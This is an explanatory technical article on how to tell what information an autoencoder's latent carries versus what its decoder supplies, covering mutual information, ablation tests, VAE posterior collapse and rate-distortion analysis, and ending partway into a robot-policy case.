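# How much of a reconstruction comes from the latent vector and how much from the decoder

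## What a decoder can produce without its latent

An autoencoder is a pair of functions, usually neural networks. The encoder compresses an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a latent, which can be a vector, a code or a short text and is usually much smaller than the input. The decoder turns the latent back into the same kind of data as the input, and this output is called the reconstruction. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data and to generate new data. Researchers also train decoders on vectors from inside language models or on brain recordings, and treat the quality of the reconstruction as evidence of what the vector or recording represents.

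The quality of a reconstruction depends on both the latent and the decoder, which can add correct details that the latent doesn't contain. Suppose someone describes a kitchen over the telephone as small, with a yellow fridge by the window, and a friend draws it. The friend also draws a sink with a tap and cupboards with handles, because kitchens usually have them. If the real kitchen has them too, the drawing is right about details that the caller never mentioned.

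Here the spoken description is the latent and the friend is the decoder. The friend's general knowledge of kitchens is the decoder prior, which is whatever a decoder has learned about outputs in general and can produce without information from the latent. If the friend also had the estate agent's floor plan, the plan would be side information, which is anything about the input that reaches the decoder by a route other than the latent. Side information is common. For example, a decoder that predicts a text word by word usually receives the true earlier words while it predicts the next one. Comparing only the finished drawing with the kitchen does not show which correct details came from the description, the friend's general knowledge or the floor plan.

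The literature on variational autoencoders uses the word "prior" for something other than the decoder prior. In these systems the encoder outputs a probability distribution over latents, and training compares it with a fixed reference distribution called the latent prior, usually a standard normal. *Variational Encoders and Autoencoders* (Duraisamy, 2021) makes the difference easy to see by writing the encoder, the decoder and the latent prior as three separate distributions. In the telephone example, the latent prior would describe which sentences tend to come over the telephone, and the decoder prior would describe kitchens. To see the effect of the decoder prior, one can draw a latent at random from the latent prior and decode it. The latent wasn't encoded from any input, so whatever looks right about the result comes from what the decoder has learned.

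### Information in bits

The entropy of an input X is the average uncertainty about it before anyone has observed anything: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has only 0.286 bits, since its outcome is seldom a surprise. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the latent Z is known, and the mutual information is the difference:

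I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

When the decoder also has side information C, the relevant quantity is what the latent adds to it:

I(X;Z|C) = H(X|C) − H(X|C,Z).

The conditional mutual information I(X;Z|C) is lower than I(X;Z) when C repeats what the latent holds, and can be higher when the latent is informative only in combination with C. In total, the decoder receives I(X;C) + I(X;Z|C) of information about X.

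The data processing inequality limits what a decoder can recover about its input. If the reconstruction X̂ depends on the input X only through the latent Z, then I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;Z), however large the decoder is and however long it was trained. With side information, the limit is the sum just given. Decoding itself adds no information about the particular input, but a reconstruction can still contain more correct detail than the latent determines, such as the tap in the drawing. If side information is ruled out, the extra detail can only come from learned statistics or luck.

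### Ten binary positions

A small example shows how poorly a score can reflect the amount of information. Suppose an input has ten independent binary positions. Eight of them each equal 1 with probability 0.95, and the other two with probability 0.5. The decoder has learned these probabilities perfectly, and its score is the expected share of positions it gets right.

Suppose an input has ten independent bits, of which eight are 1 with probability 0.95 and two are fair coin flips. Without a latent, the decoder does best by outputting 1 in the eight biased positions and either value in the other two. On average it gets (8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 86% of the bits right. A latent that holds one of the coin flips raises this to 91%, and a latent that holds both raises it to 96%. The entropy of the input is 8 × 0.286 + 2 × 1 = 4.29 bits, so the decoder reaches 96% with a latent that holds 2 of those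 bits, or 47% of the information.

| What the latent holds | Bits | Share of 4.29 bits | Positions right | Rescaled score | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 86% | 0% | 17% |
| One coin | 1 | 23% | 91% | 36% | 33% |
| Both coins | 2 | 47% | 96% | 71% | 66% |
| The eight biased positions | 2.29 | 53% | 90% | 29% | 25% |
| Everything | 4.29 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

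Requiring an exact match does not help much in judging what the latent holds. With both coins in the latent, about two-thirds of reconstructions match the input in every position, and someone who saw them might well wrongly conclude that the latent holds the whole input.

A more natural repair is to subtract the score that the decoder reaches without the latent and rescale the rest, so that 86% becomes zero and 100% becomes one. For both coins this gives (0.96 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86) = 71%. The rescaled score removes the credit for the decoder prior, but it is not the share of information either, because the score counts positions, while entropy measures how unpredictable they are. Knowing a coin adds five points to the score for one bit. Knowing a biased position adds half a point for 0.286 bits, or about 1.7 points per bit. An encoder optimized for the score will therefore store the coins first.

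The latent in the fourth row holds more information than the two coins do but yields a worse reconstruction. Such reversals also occur outside toy cases. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) built Gaussian models of the image patches that four layers of an image-recognition network receive, so that they could calculate the mutual information exactly. In three of the four layers, the trained filters carried less information about the patch than random filters did (206 bits against 261 in one case). In two of those three, the trained filters still allowed a more accurate reconstruction when noise was low. This can happen because squared error gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, whereas mutual information counts every direction that the encoder resolves. That mechanism is general, although four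 layers are a small sample.

When a decoder outputs probabilities, its log loss (−log₂ of the probability it gave to the true input) does track information. In the example, the average loss is 4.29 bits with no latent and 2.29 bits with both coins, and the difference is exactly the 2 bits that the latent holds. The match is exact because the example assumes that the decoder's probabilities are correct. A real decoder's probabilities may be wrong, so its loss reflects both the information missing from the latent and the information the decoder fails to extract from it.

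### Present, usable and used

Suppose the latent in the ten-position example holds a single bit, which records whether the two coins agree. The mutual information is 1 bit, but no decoder can use it to raise the score above 86%, because each coin taken alone still has even odds. If side information supplies the value of one coin, the latent bit determines the other, and the score can rise from 91% with the side information alone to 96%. This requires a decoder that can compare the two bits. A logistic regression on the two bits cannot express the comparison, so it leaves the second coin at even odds. A larger network could express it, but may still fail to do so if training settled on a solution that does not use the latent.

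There are three separate questions: what information the latent contains, what part of it a given kind of decoder could use, and what part this decoder does use. Much of the confusion over reconstructions comes from measuring one of these and reporting it as another.

Mutual information is the standard measure of whether a latent contains information about the input, but it doesn't show whether a vector inside a neural network holds that information in a useful form. If the ten positions are written as digits after a binary point, the whole input becomes one real number between 0 and 1. Different inputs give different numbers, so a latent consisting of that single number formally contains all 4.29 bits. The same holds for almost any noiseless function from discrete inputs to real numbers. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a table that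 assigns each sentence an arbitrary unique integer. That integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the vector that a trained language model computes from it.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is infinite in networks with no internal randomness and smooth, strictly increasing activation functions. For discrete inputs, it equals the input's entropy, H(X), for almost all weights, and training cannot change it. Earlier studies had reported that it rises and falls during training, but they had sorted the activations into bins before measuring it. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement on 4,096 inputs with smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged on a constant ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats (12 bits).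 The binned estimates had measured how tightly the activations cluster. A later review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), calls estimating mutual information in such networks "problematic, if not futile".

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard GPT-type models, under ordinary random initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely never give the same vector at the last position. They also compared 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no collisions. The last vector therefore almost surely determines the entire prompt, but the paper gives no efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector alone and leaves the problem open. Its recovery algorithm uses the vectors at every position and identifies one token (a word or piece of a word)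 at a time, by trying candidates until one reproduces the observed vector. The algorithm recovered every token in a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. A tenth of these prompts were random token sequences, for which knowledge of English would not have helped, so the success did not depend on a decoder prior.

Even when the vector certainly contains the information, the score depends on how extensively the decoder searches. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran a different search on the last-layer vectors of GPT-2, an early language model, for prompts of ten tokens. It recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. With twice the maximum number of search steps and five times as many candidate tokens per position, it recovered 97.5%. Both runs used last-layer vectors from the same model, though the samples of prompts differed in size.

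To measure the information in a latent usefully, one has to limit how precisely it can be read. Adding noise is one of three usual ways to do this. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, and small amounts barely changed performance on a digit-recognition task (50 errors on average without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1). The mutual information then measures roughly how many groups of inputs can still be distinguished despite the noise. Spiridonov and colleagues also had to add noise when they tested encoders on black-and-white patches of nine pixels, because without it every encoder would have received a perfect score.

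Quantisation, which restricts each number to a few levels, also works. A latent of d numbers with m levels each can hold at most d × log₂ m bits, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses low-precision networks so that the mutual information can be calculated exactly and isn't trivially maximal. In the ten-position example, keeping only two binary digits of the single real number preserves 2 bits if the encoder wrote the coins first, but 0.57 bits if it wrote two biased positions first. The noiseless measure gave 4.29 bits for both encoders. They differ in how they lay out the information, which matters for any real decoder.

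The remaining way is to limit the decoder itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory the ciphertext carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an unlimited reader could break the code. To a reader with limited means it carries almost none. They therefore fix a family V of permitted decoders and define H_V(X|Z) as the lowest average −log probability of the true X that any member of the family attains when it receives Z. H_V(X|∅) is the same quantity when the decoder receives nothing. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

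I_V(Z→X) = H_V(X|∅) − H_V(X|Z).

If the family V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear decoders with Gaussian outputs of fixed variance, usable information is the fraction of variance explained (one minus the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean), multiplied by the total variance of the input. The definition also includes the decoder prior, as the term being subtracted.

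Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, because decrypting a message increases it. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion, since decryption adds no information about the message. It only makes what the ciphertext already determined accessible to a reader with limited computing power.

Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to side information. They train one simple classifier on the side information and the representation, train another on the side information and a vector of zeros, and subtract the second classifier's performance from the first's. They used this to measure how much information about parts of speech each layer of ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word vectors, contributes. The older measure, a plain difference from the word vectors alone, gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. With the word vectors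 supplied to both classifiers, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word vectors could supply anyway.

### Taking the latent away

Whether a particular trained decoder uses its latent is a question about cause and effect, and the direct way to answer it is to interfere with the latent and watch the score. The no-latent baseline is the score reached when the latent is absent or uninformative and everything else stays the same, side information included. The shuffled-latent test gives the decoder the latent of a different input and measures how much the score falls. (A random-encoder control, which puts an untrained encoder in place of the trained one, asks instead what training added to the latent.)

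There are two ways to obtain a no-latent baseline, and they can give different results. One is to train a new decoder with a constant in place of the latent, as Hewitt and colleagues do with a vector of zeros. The zeros are harmless there because the classifier is trained on them from the start. This gives a fair estimate of what a decoder of that design can produce without a latent, but it measures a different decoder from the one under study.

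One can also replace the existing decoder's latent with zeros at test time. This tests the decoder being studied, but a zero vector may be unlike anything it received in training. Even with a standard normal latent prior, where zero is the most probable point, a typical latent of 100 dimensions has a length of about 10, and vectors near zero almost never occur. The output may then break down for reasons unrelated to missing information, and the test would overstate how much the latent contributes. Using the average latent instead usually disrupts the decoder less. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports this difference for components inside language models, where zeros are more likely than averages to push later components outside their normal range.

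The shuffled-latent test avoids strange vectors by using only real latents, but a latent from the wrong input gives the decoder wrong information. In the last row of the table, the latent holds all ten positions and the decoder copies them out. With a latent from another input, the decoder still gets each coin right half the time, but it gets a biased position right only when the two inputs agree, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The score drops from 100% to 82.4%, below the 86% that a decoder reaches with no latent. The test therefore overstates the latent's contribution as 17.6 points instead of 14.

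Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or contradicts information the network has from elsewhere. To separate the two, they find the constant replacement that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from another uninformative replacement must be spoofing. They tested this on attention heads and other internal components of GPT-2, in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage done by zeros, 33.0% of the damage done by the average value, and 17.7% of the damage done by a value from another input. These proportions need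 not carry over to the latents of an autoencoder, but the same reasoning applies. It suggests that a large fall in reconstruction quality when latents are shuffled is, by itself, weak evidence of how much a latent contributes.

Side information makes the problem worse, because a shuffled latent may be natural on its own while its combination with the true side information never occurred in the decoder's training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of replacement often take a network outside its natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. Distinguishing harmless cases from harmful ones is still a research problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) aims to provide known harmful cases for scoring detection methods.

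Shuffling can also understate how much the decoder relies on the latent. If the substitute latent comes from a very similar input, much of its information is still correct, so the score may hardly change even if the decoder relies on the latent completely. When neither zeroing nor shuffling the latent changes the score, even for quite different inputs, the result shows only that this decoder doesn't use the latent. In a variational autoencoder the latent may be empty, a state called posterior collapse, but in other systems it may hold information that a different decoder could read.

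## Variational autoencoders whose decoders ignore the latent

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can finish training with an empty latent because its training loss charges for whatever the latent carries. The encoder's distribution over latents for an input x, written q(z|x), is usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance in each dimension. The decoder receives a latent z drawn from that distribution and gives a probability p(x|z) to every possible output. Training minimises the sum of two costs, averaged over the data:

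loss = D + R = E[−log p(x|z)] + E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))].

The distortion D is the decoder's log loss on the true input. The rate R measures how far the encoder's distribution q for each input is from the latent prior p(z), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q − log p], is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, D and R are both in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Papers often report the loss D + R with its sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound (ELBO), because it is a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to the data.

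If the encoder outputs the latent prior for every input, the rate is zero, but the latent gives the decoder no information about the input. Encoding some of that information lowers the loss only if it reduces the distortion by more nats than it adds to the rate.

Each bit of rate often removes exactly one bit of distortion. This happens in the ten-position example when the decoder's probabilities are correct and the latent prior matches how often each latent occurs. An empty latent has a rate of 0 bits and a distortion of 4.29. A latent that holds both coins has a rate of 2 bits, since it takes four equally likely values, and a distortion of 2.29. A latent that holds all ten positions has a rate of 4.29 bits and a distortion of 0. The total is 4.29 bits in all three cases, so minimizing the loss does not favor a full latent over an empty one.

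### Why a strong decoder gains nothing

In practice, when a VAE could fit the data equally well with or without the latent, training tends to leave the latent empty. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) explained why in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* by treating the VAE as a method of sending data.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit x, and both sender and receiver have the trained encoder and decoder. The sender draws a latent z from q(z|x) and transmits it in a code built for the latent prior, which costs −log p(z). The sender then transmits x in a code built for the decoder's predictions, which costs −log p(x|z). This overpays for the latent, because any other draw from q(z|x) would have served as well. The sender can therefore let a second message, instead of chance, determine the draw. Once the receiver has recovered x, it can run the encoder too, see which of the possible latents the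 sender picked, and read off the second message. On average that message is worth the entropy of q(z|x), and the sender gets this amount back. The net cost is

E[log q(z|x) − log p(z) − log p(x|z)] = R + D,

which is exactly the training loss. The scheme is called bits-back coding.

No code can use fewer nats on average than the entropy of the data, H. Chen and colleagues show that the bits-back code needs at least

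H + E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))].

Here p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over latents that the decoder and the latent prior imply for x by Bayes' rule. An encoder limited to simple Gaussians rarely matches it exactly, so a latent that carries information usually incurs an extra penalty.

An autoregressive decoder predicts each word or pixel from the earlier ones. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts or images is a product of such predictions, with no latent in it, so a powerful enough decoder can reach H by itself. When the decoder ignores z, the true posterior is the latent prior, which the encoder can match exactly, and the loss equals H. Using z can't bring the loss below H, and any mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior adds to it. In the ten-position example, an encoder that misses the true posterior by 0.1 bits would have a loss of 4.39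 bits, against 4.29 for the empty latent. Collapse is then the best solution, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

The argument assumes a decoder that can model the data completely. A weaker decoder still needs information from the latent, and Chen and colleagues made use of this by giving the decoder only a small window of pixels around the one it was predicting. Such a decoder can model texture without the latent but needs it for an object's overall shape. The information in the latent therefore depends on what the decoder can't infer from the pixels it is given.

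Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) had already run into the problem with text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Their decoder was a recurrent network that generated a sentence one word at a time, and during training it received the true earlier words as well as the latent vector. Nearly every straightforward training run ended with a KL of zero and a model no better than an ordinary language model.

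They then raised the weight on the KL term gradually from zero to one during training (KL annealing) and replaced some of the earlier words with a placeholder (word dropout). On test sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, the resulting VAE had a loss of 101 nats per sentence, of which 2 were KL, while the language model without a latent had a loss of 100. The latent therefore reduced distortion by one nat but added two nats of KL.

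When Bowman and colleagues withheld all the earlier words from the decoder, the VAE's loss was 125 nats, including a KL of 15, against 135 for a language model that also lacked those words. The latent added 15 nats of rate but removed 25 nats of distortion, which lowered the total loss by 10 nats. The VAE's loss was still far higher than the 100 nats that the ordinary language model reached from the earlier words alone.

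### Reading the rate and the distortion

A model that stores information in its latent can have the same total loss as one that doesn't, so Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, proposed reporting the two parts of the loss, rate and distortion, separately. They trained one architecture with a strong autoregressive decoder on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and varied only β, the weight on the rate in training. The rates, distortions and totals are in nats.

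| β | Rate | Distortion | Total | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Good digits, unrelated to the input |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, other details differ |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Digit and individual style preserved |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly pixel-perfect |

The first two models differ by only 0.3 nats in total loss, yet one reconstructs an 8 as a 3. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, Alemi and colleagues found 14 models with losses below 91.2 nats whose rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

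Rate and distortion also bound the mutual information between input and latent:

H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

H is the entropy of the true data distribution and does not depend on the model. I is the mutual information between x and z when x comes from the data and z from the encoder, so neither the decoder nor the latent prior affects it. Besides the data and encoder, D depends on the decoder and R depends on the latent prior. The lower bound holds because no decoder's log loss can be smaller than H(X|Z), the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. A poor decoder raises D and loosens the lower bound, while a badly matched latent prior raises R and loosens the upper bound.

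The upper bound is more useful, because one can calculate R from the model, whereas H is unknown for real data. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues reached a lowest loss of 80.2 nats, which is an upper limit on H. Subtracting the second model's distortion from 80.2 gives an estimate of 6.1 nats for the lower bound, close to the model's rate of 6.2. But if the true H is below 80.2, the latent may hold less than 6.1 nats. A high rate therefore doesn't establish how much the latent holds, although a rate near zero does mean that it holds almost no information.

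Alemi and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset in which the true latent carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. With ordinary training, the model reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 nats, and its latents separated the two classes that had generated the data. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

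### Why a positive KL proves nothing by itself

The gap between R and I has an exact form. Let q(z) be the aggregate latent distribution, which is the average of q(z|x) over all inputs. Inserting it into the definition of the rate gives

R = E[log q(z|x)/p(z)] = E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/p(z)] = I + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first part is the mutual information. The second is the mismatch between the overall distribution of latents the encoder produces and the latent prior, which does not measure how well the latent distinguishes inputs. If an encoder gives every input the same Gaussian, with mean 3 and variance 1, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the KL is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats per dimension, or 45 nats for ten dimensions, even though the latent carries no information about the input.

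The split also shows that how much information the latent carries depends on the population of inputs. If the population is only the N training images, the mutual information can't exceed ln N, because that is enough to identify any one of them. For 60,000 images the limit is 11.0 nats, so most of a rate of 156 nats would be mismatch. Over all the digits people might write, the mutual information for the same encoder could be higher.

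*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run on Yelp reviews with KL annealing. The KL rose early on while the estimated mutual information stayed small, and the posterior later collapsed.

Their results on Omniglot are harder to interpret. As He and colleagues raised β from 0.2 to 0.8, the average KL fell from 69.6 to 10.0 nats, while the estimated mutual information stayed between 3.84 and 3.93. This plateau may reflect the estimator's limit as much as the content of the latent. They had to approximate q(z) from a sample of encoded inputs, and they warn that the resulting estimate is biased. If such a sample has B inputs and includes the one that produced z, the estimate can't rise much above ln B, and ln 50 is 3.91. It is therefore uncertain whether mismatch really accounts for about 66 nats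 of the first model's KL.

Many papers also count active units. A latent dimension i is active if the mean that the encoder gives it varies enough from input to input:

A_i = Var_x(E[z_i | x]) > 0.01.

The constant encoder with mean 3 has no active units, so counting active units detects the collapse that the KL misses. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) counts a dimension as collapsed if its KL is below a small threshold for nearly all inputs, so its measure would also miss this case. But the number of active units doesn't measure how much information they carry. If the means vary with variance 0.02 and the encoder's noise has variance 1, the dimension counts as active but carries at most ½ ln 1.02, or about 0.01 nats. The count also describes only the encoder, so a dimension can be active even if the decoder ignores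 it.

### When the latent holds part of the content

Collapse can affect only some of a model's latents. A hierarchical VAE has many layers of latents and generates them from the top down, with each layer depending on those above it. Kuzina and Tomczak (2023), in *Discouraging Posterior Collapse in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders Using Context*, trained one with 29 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. To find out what the top layers held, they took those layers from the encoder, drew all the lower ones from the latent prior, and compared the decoded image with the input.

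The top latents, down to about the fifth layer, carried little or no information about the input. The similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.6 to 0.8 between the fifth and tenth layers. Only about 7% of the model's 105,000 latent dimensions were active. Kuzina and Tomczak then built a version whose top layer was a fixed, heavily compressed copy of the image. That layer alone brought the similarity above 0.8, so the test can detect information in the top layer.

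Removing latents this way disrupts the decoder less than setting them to zero, because the decoder receives the sort of values it would get when generating new images. However, the test measures only what the top layers determine by themselves, so it misses information that is useful only in combination with particular lower latents.

In *Implicit Autoencoders*, Makhzani (2018) deliberately divided the content between the latent and the decoder. His decoder receives the latent and a vector of random noise, and a second network classifies each pair of image and latent as genuine or reconstructed. Unlike an ordinary reconstruction loss, which penalises the encoder for every detail it drops, the resulting loss allows the encoder to drop details as long as the decoder replaces them with ones that are plausible for that latent.

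With a latent of 20 dimensions and no noise, the model reproduced MNIST digits almost perfectly. With 10 latent dimensions and 100 of noise, the latent kept the identity of the digit and the noise varied its style. With only 5 latent dimensions, the digits 3, 5 and 8 shared latents, and the decoder could return any of the three. On photographs of house numbers, a latent of 75 dimensions kept the middle digit, while the decoder generated new digits on either side in a matching style. On faces, a latent of 50 dimensions kept the general shape, and the noise determined features such as glasses, moustaches and smiles.

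The invented house numbers look as convincing as the real ones. One can tell them apart by decoding the same latent several times with different noise, since whatever changes did not come from the latent. But a detail that stays the same may come from either the latent or the decoder prior. Makhzani concludes that the sizes of the latent and noise vectors give full control over how information is divided between them. His evidence is sample images, and the sizes alone don't fix how many bits each part carries, because a single real number can in principle hold an entire input.

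### Disputed causes

Bowman and many later researchers blamed the KL term, which pushes the encoder towards the prior before the latent has become useful. Chen and colleagues blamed the combination of strong decoders and imprecise encoders. Two papers from 2019 gave other explanations.

He et al. (2019) attribute collapse to the order in which the two networks learn. They trained a VAE with a single latent dimension on synthetic sequences and, at several stages, compared the encoder's distribution with the true posterior implied by the decoder. At first, neither distribution depended on the input. The true posterior began to differ between inputs first, which means the decoder had started to use the latent. The encoder still gave every input nearly the same distribution. Because the latent therefore carried almost no information about the input, the decoder gradually stopped using it.

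To test this explanation, He and colleagues updated the encoder many times before each decoder update, until the estimated mutual information stopped rising, and left the loss and architecture unchanged. On Yelp reviews, the KL rose from 0 to 3.4 nats and the estimated loss per review fell from 358.3 to 356.9, compared with 358.1 for a language model with no latent. The collapsed solution was not the best one available, contrary to what Chen and colleagues' argument predicts for an ideal decoder. But even with the improved training, the latent lowered the loss by only about one nat in 358 relative to the language model, and on a set of Yahoo texts it gave no improvement until they added KL annealing.

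Lucas and colleagues show that collapse can happen without a KL term or a strong decoder. They analysed VAEs in which both networks are linear and the output has Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. Suppose the data have variance λ along some direction. A latent dimension can add variance w² there, for a total of σ² + w², and the likelihood of the data is highest when w² = λ − σ². If σ² is larger than λ, the likelihood alone favours w = 0, and the latent dimension stays unused. They also proved that in linear VAEs, replacing the likelihood with the ELBO adds no new local optima where training could get stuck.

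They then trained deeper, nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST. With σ² fixed at 10, 90% of the dimensions collapsed. With σ² fixed at 1, the value in many public implementations, 27% collapsed, and at 0.01 none did. When the model learned σ² during training, the share of collapsed dimensions still depended on the starting value. It was 74% when σ² started at 10 and 27% when it started at 0.001, although σ² ended up at similar values. The model that started at 1 had the lowest loss, with 48% of its dimensions collapsed, so fewer collapsed dimensions did not mean a better model.

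These explanations concern different decoders and can all be right. Lucas and colleagues' argument applies to decoders with Gaussian noise, and a decoder that predicts words has no noise variance σ² to set too high. He and colleagues found the lag in recurrent decoders of discrete sequences. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the noise-based account by deriving that the whole latent collapses once the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, which is the variance along the direction where the data vary most. They describe the collapse as abrupt and report that experiments with several architectures agree with the threshold. *λ-VAE* (2026), however, argues that earlier remedies lack a unified account of the causes, and offers its own.

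### What the remedies change

| Remedy | What it changes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| KL annealing | Weight on the rate, early in training | Collapse often returns at full weight |
| β below 1 | Weight on the rate, throughout | Poorer fit to the data |
| Free bits | No pressure on a dimension's KL below a threshold | Reports of unstable training |
| Target rate | Penalty for missing a chosen rate | The model may still miss it |
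| Word dropout, narrow window | Decoder's side information | Weaker decoder |
| Extra encoder updates | Balance between the two networks' training | Two to four times the training time |
| Smaller or learned σ² | Noise of a Gaussian decoder | Sensitive to the starting value |

In He and colleagues' experiments, KL annealing alone left the KL at 0.0 on both text datasets. Lucas and colleagues also found that the posterior typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed. Permanently lowering the KL weight, β, keeps the latent in use, but on Omniglot a β of 0.2 raised the estimated loss from 89.4 to 106.0 nats. Lucas and colleagues point out that for a Gaussian decoder, lowering β has the same effect on training as lowering σ², if the learning rate is also adjusted.

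Free bits remove the incentive to push the KL below the threshold, and the related delta-VAE chooses the distributions so that the encoder can never match the latent prior exactly. Both methods protect the KL, but the split of the rate shows that this does not necessarily protect information. In principle, an encoder could satisfy either method with a constant offset from the prior, which carries no information about the input. Setting a target rate has the same weakness, and *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) adds that a model may not meet its target.

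Later remedies mostly change the encoder or the link between latents and outputs. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) normalises the encoder's output across each batch of inputs, which adds almost no training time. Some other methods guarantee that different latents lead to different output distributions, but they restrict the architecture. To avoid this restriction, *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) replaces the guarantee with an additional loss on reconstructing the latent.

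### The limits of estimating mutual information

The mutual information between input and latent would show whether a remedy has worked, but it is hard to estimate from samples. In a popular contrastive approach, a network receives an input and K latents, only one of which came from that input, and gives each latent a probability of being the right one. If the network's average log loss is L, then log K − L is a lower bound on the mutual information. Since L can't be negative, the estimate can't exceed log K. With 1,024 latents, that limit is 6.9 nats, even if the true mutual information is 100 nats.

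Better networks can't remove this kind of limit. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use N samples to guarantee with high confidence a lower bound larger than the order of ln N. This is because a sample without repeats looks much the same whether it came from an unlimited range of inputs or from a pool of roughly N² of them. In the second case, the entropy, and therefore the mutual information, is at most about 2 ln N. Certifying 100 nats would require a number of samples exponential in 100.

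The theorem does not affect upper bounds, so a low rate remains good evidence of an empty latent. It also does not rule out methods that make assumptions about the data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that neural estimators become reliable if the dependence between the two variables is low-dimensional, the network is flexible enough to capture it and the sample is large enough. Under these conditions the method worked up to about 10 bits, including on 784-pixel images with only about 10,000 samples. If the dependence has nearly as many dimensions as the data, the method may need more samples than can be collected.

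*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found that no estimator was best in every case. Methods that optimise a variational bound, such as contrastive methods, needed a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. Methods that model the distributions themselves did better when mutual information was high, but they required complex models even for simple relationships. In many cases, estimates improved only after the data had been compressed. Compression can discard information, so such an estimate may be lower than the information in the original latent.

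## A robot policy whose latent carried almost nothing

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used method for training robot arms from human demonstrations, uses a VAE during training. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT and reported that policies trained on human demonstrations without the encoder almost always failed. *The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) repeated that comparison and also measured the latent directly.

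### What the encoder and decoder receive

A robot's policy turns what the robot observes into what it does next. In ACT, the policy is the VAE's decoder. It receives camera images, the current joint positions and a latent z of 32 numbers, and outputs the next 100 actions, called a chunk. Each action gives target positions for 14 joints, so a chunk has 1,400 numbers. During training, the encoder receives the joint positions and the chunk that the human demonstrator performed, but no images.

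The policy has a latent because human demonstrations vary. Someone who passes a cube from one robot arm to the other twice, from the same starting scene, will do it in slightly different places. Without a latent, the decoder has to predict the same movement for both. ACT trains on mean absolute error, which favours the median of each joint target, and Kang notes that these medians can combine into a movement nobody demonstrated. Zhao and colleagues call the latent, z, the "style variable" because it is meant to specify which variant the decoder reproduces.

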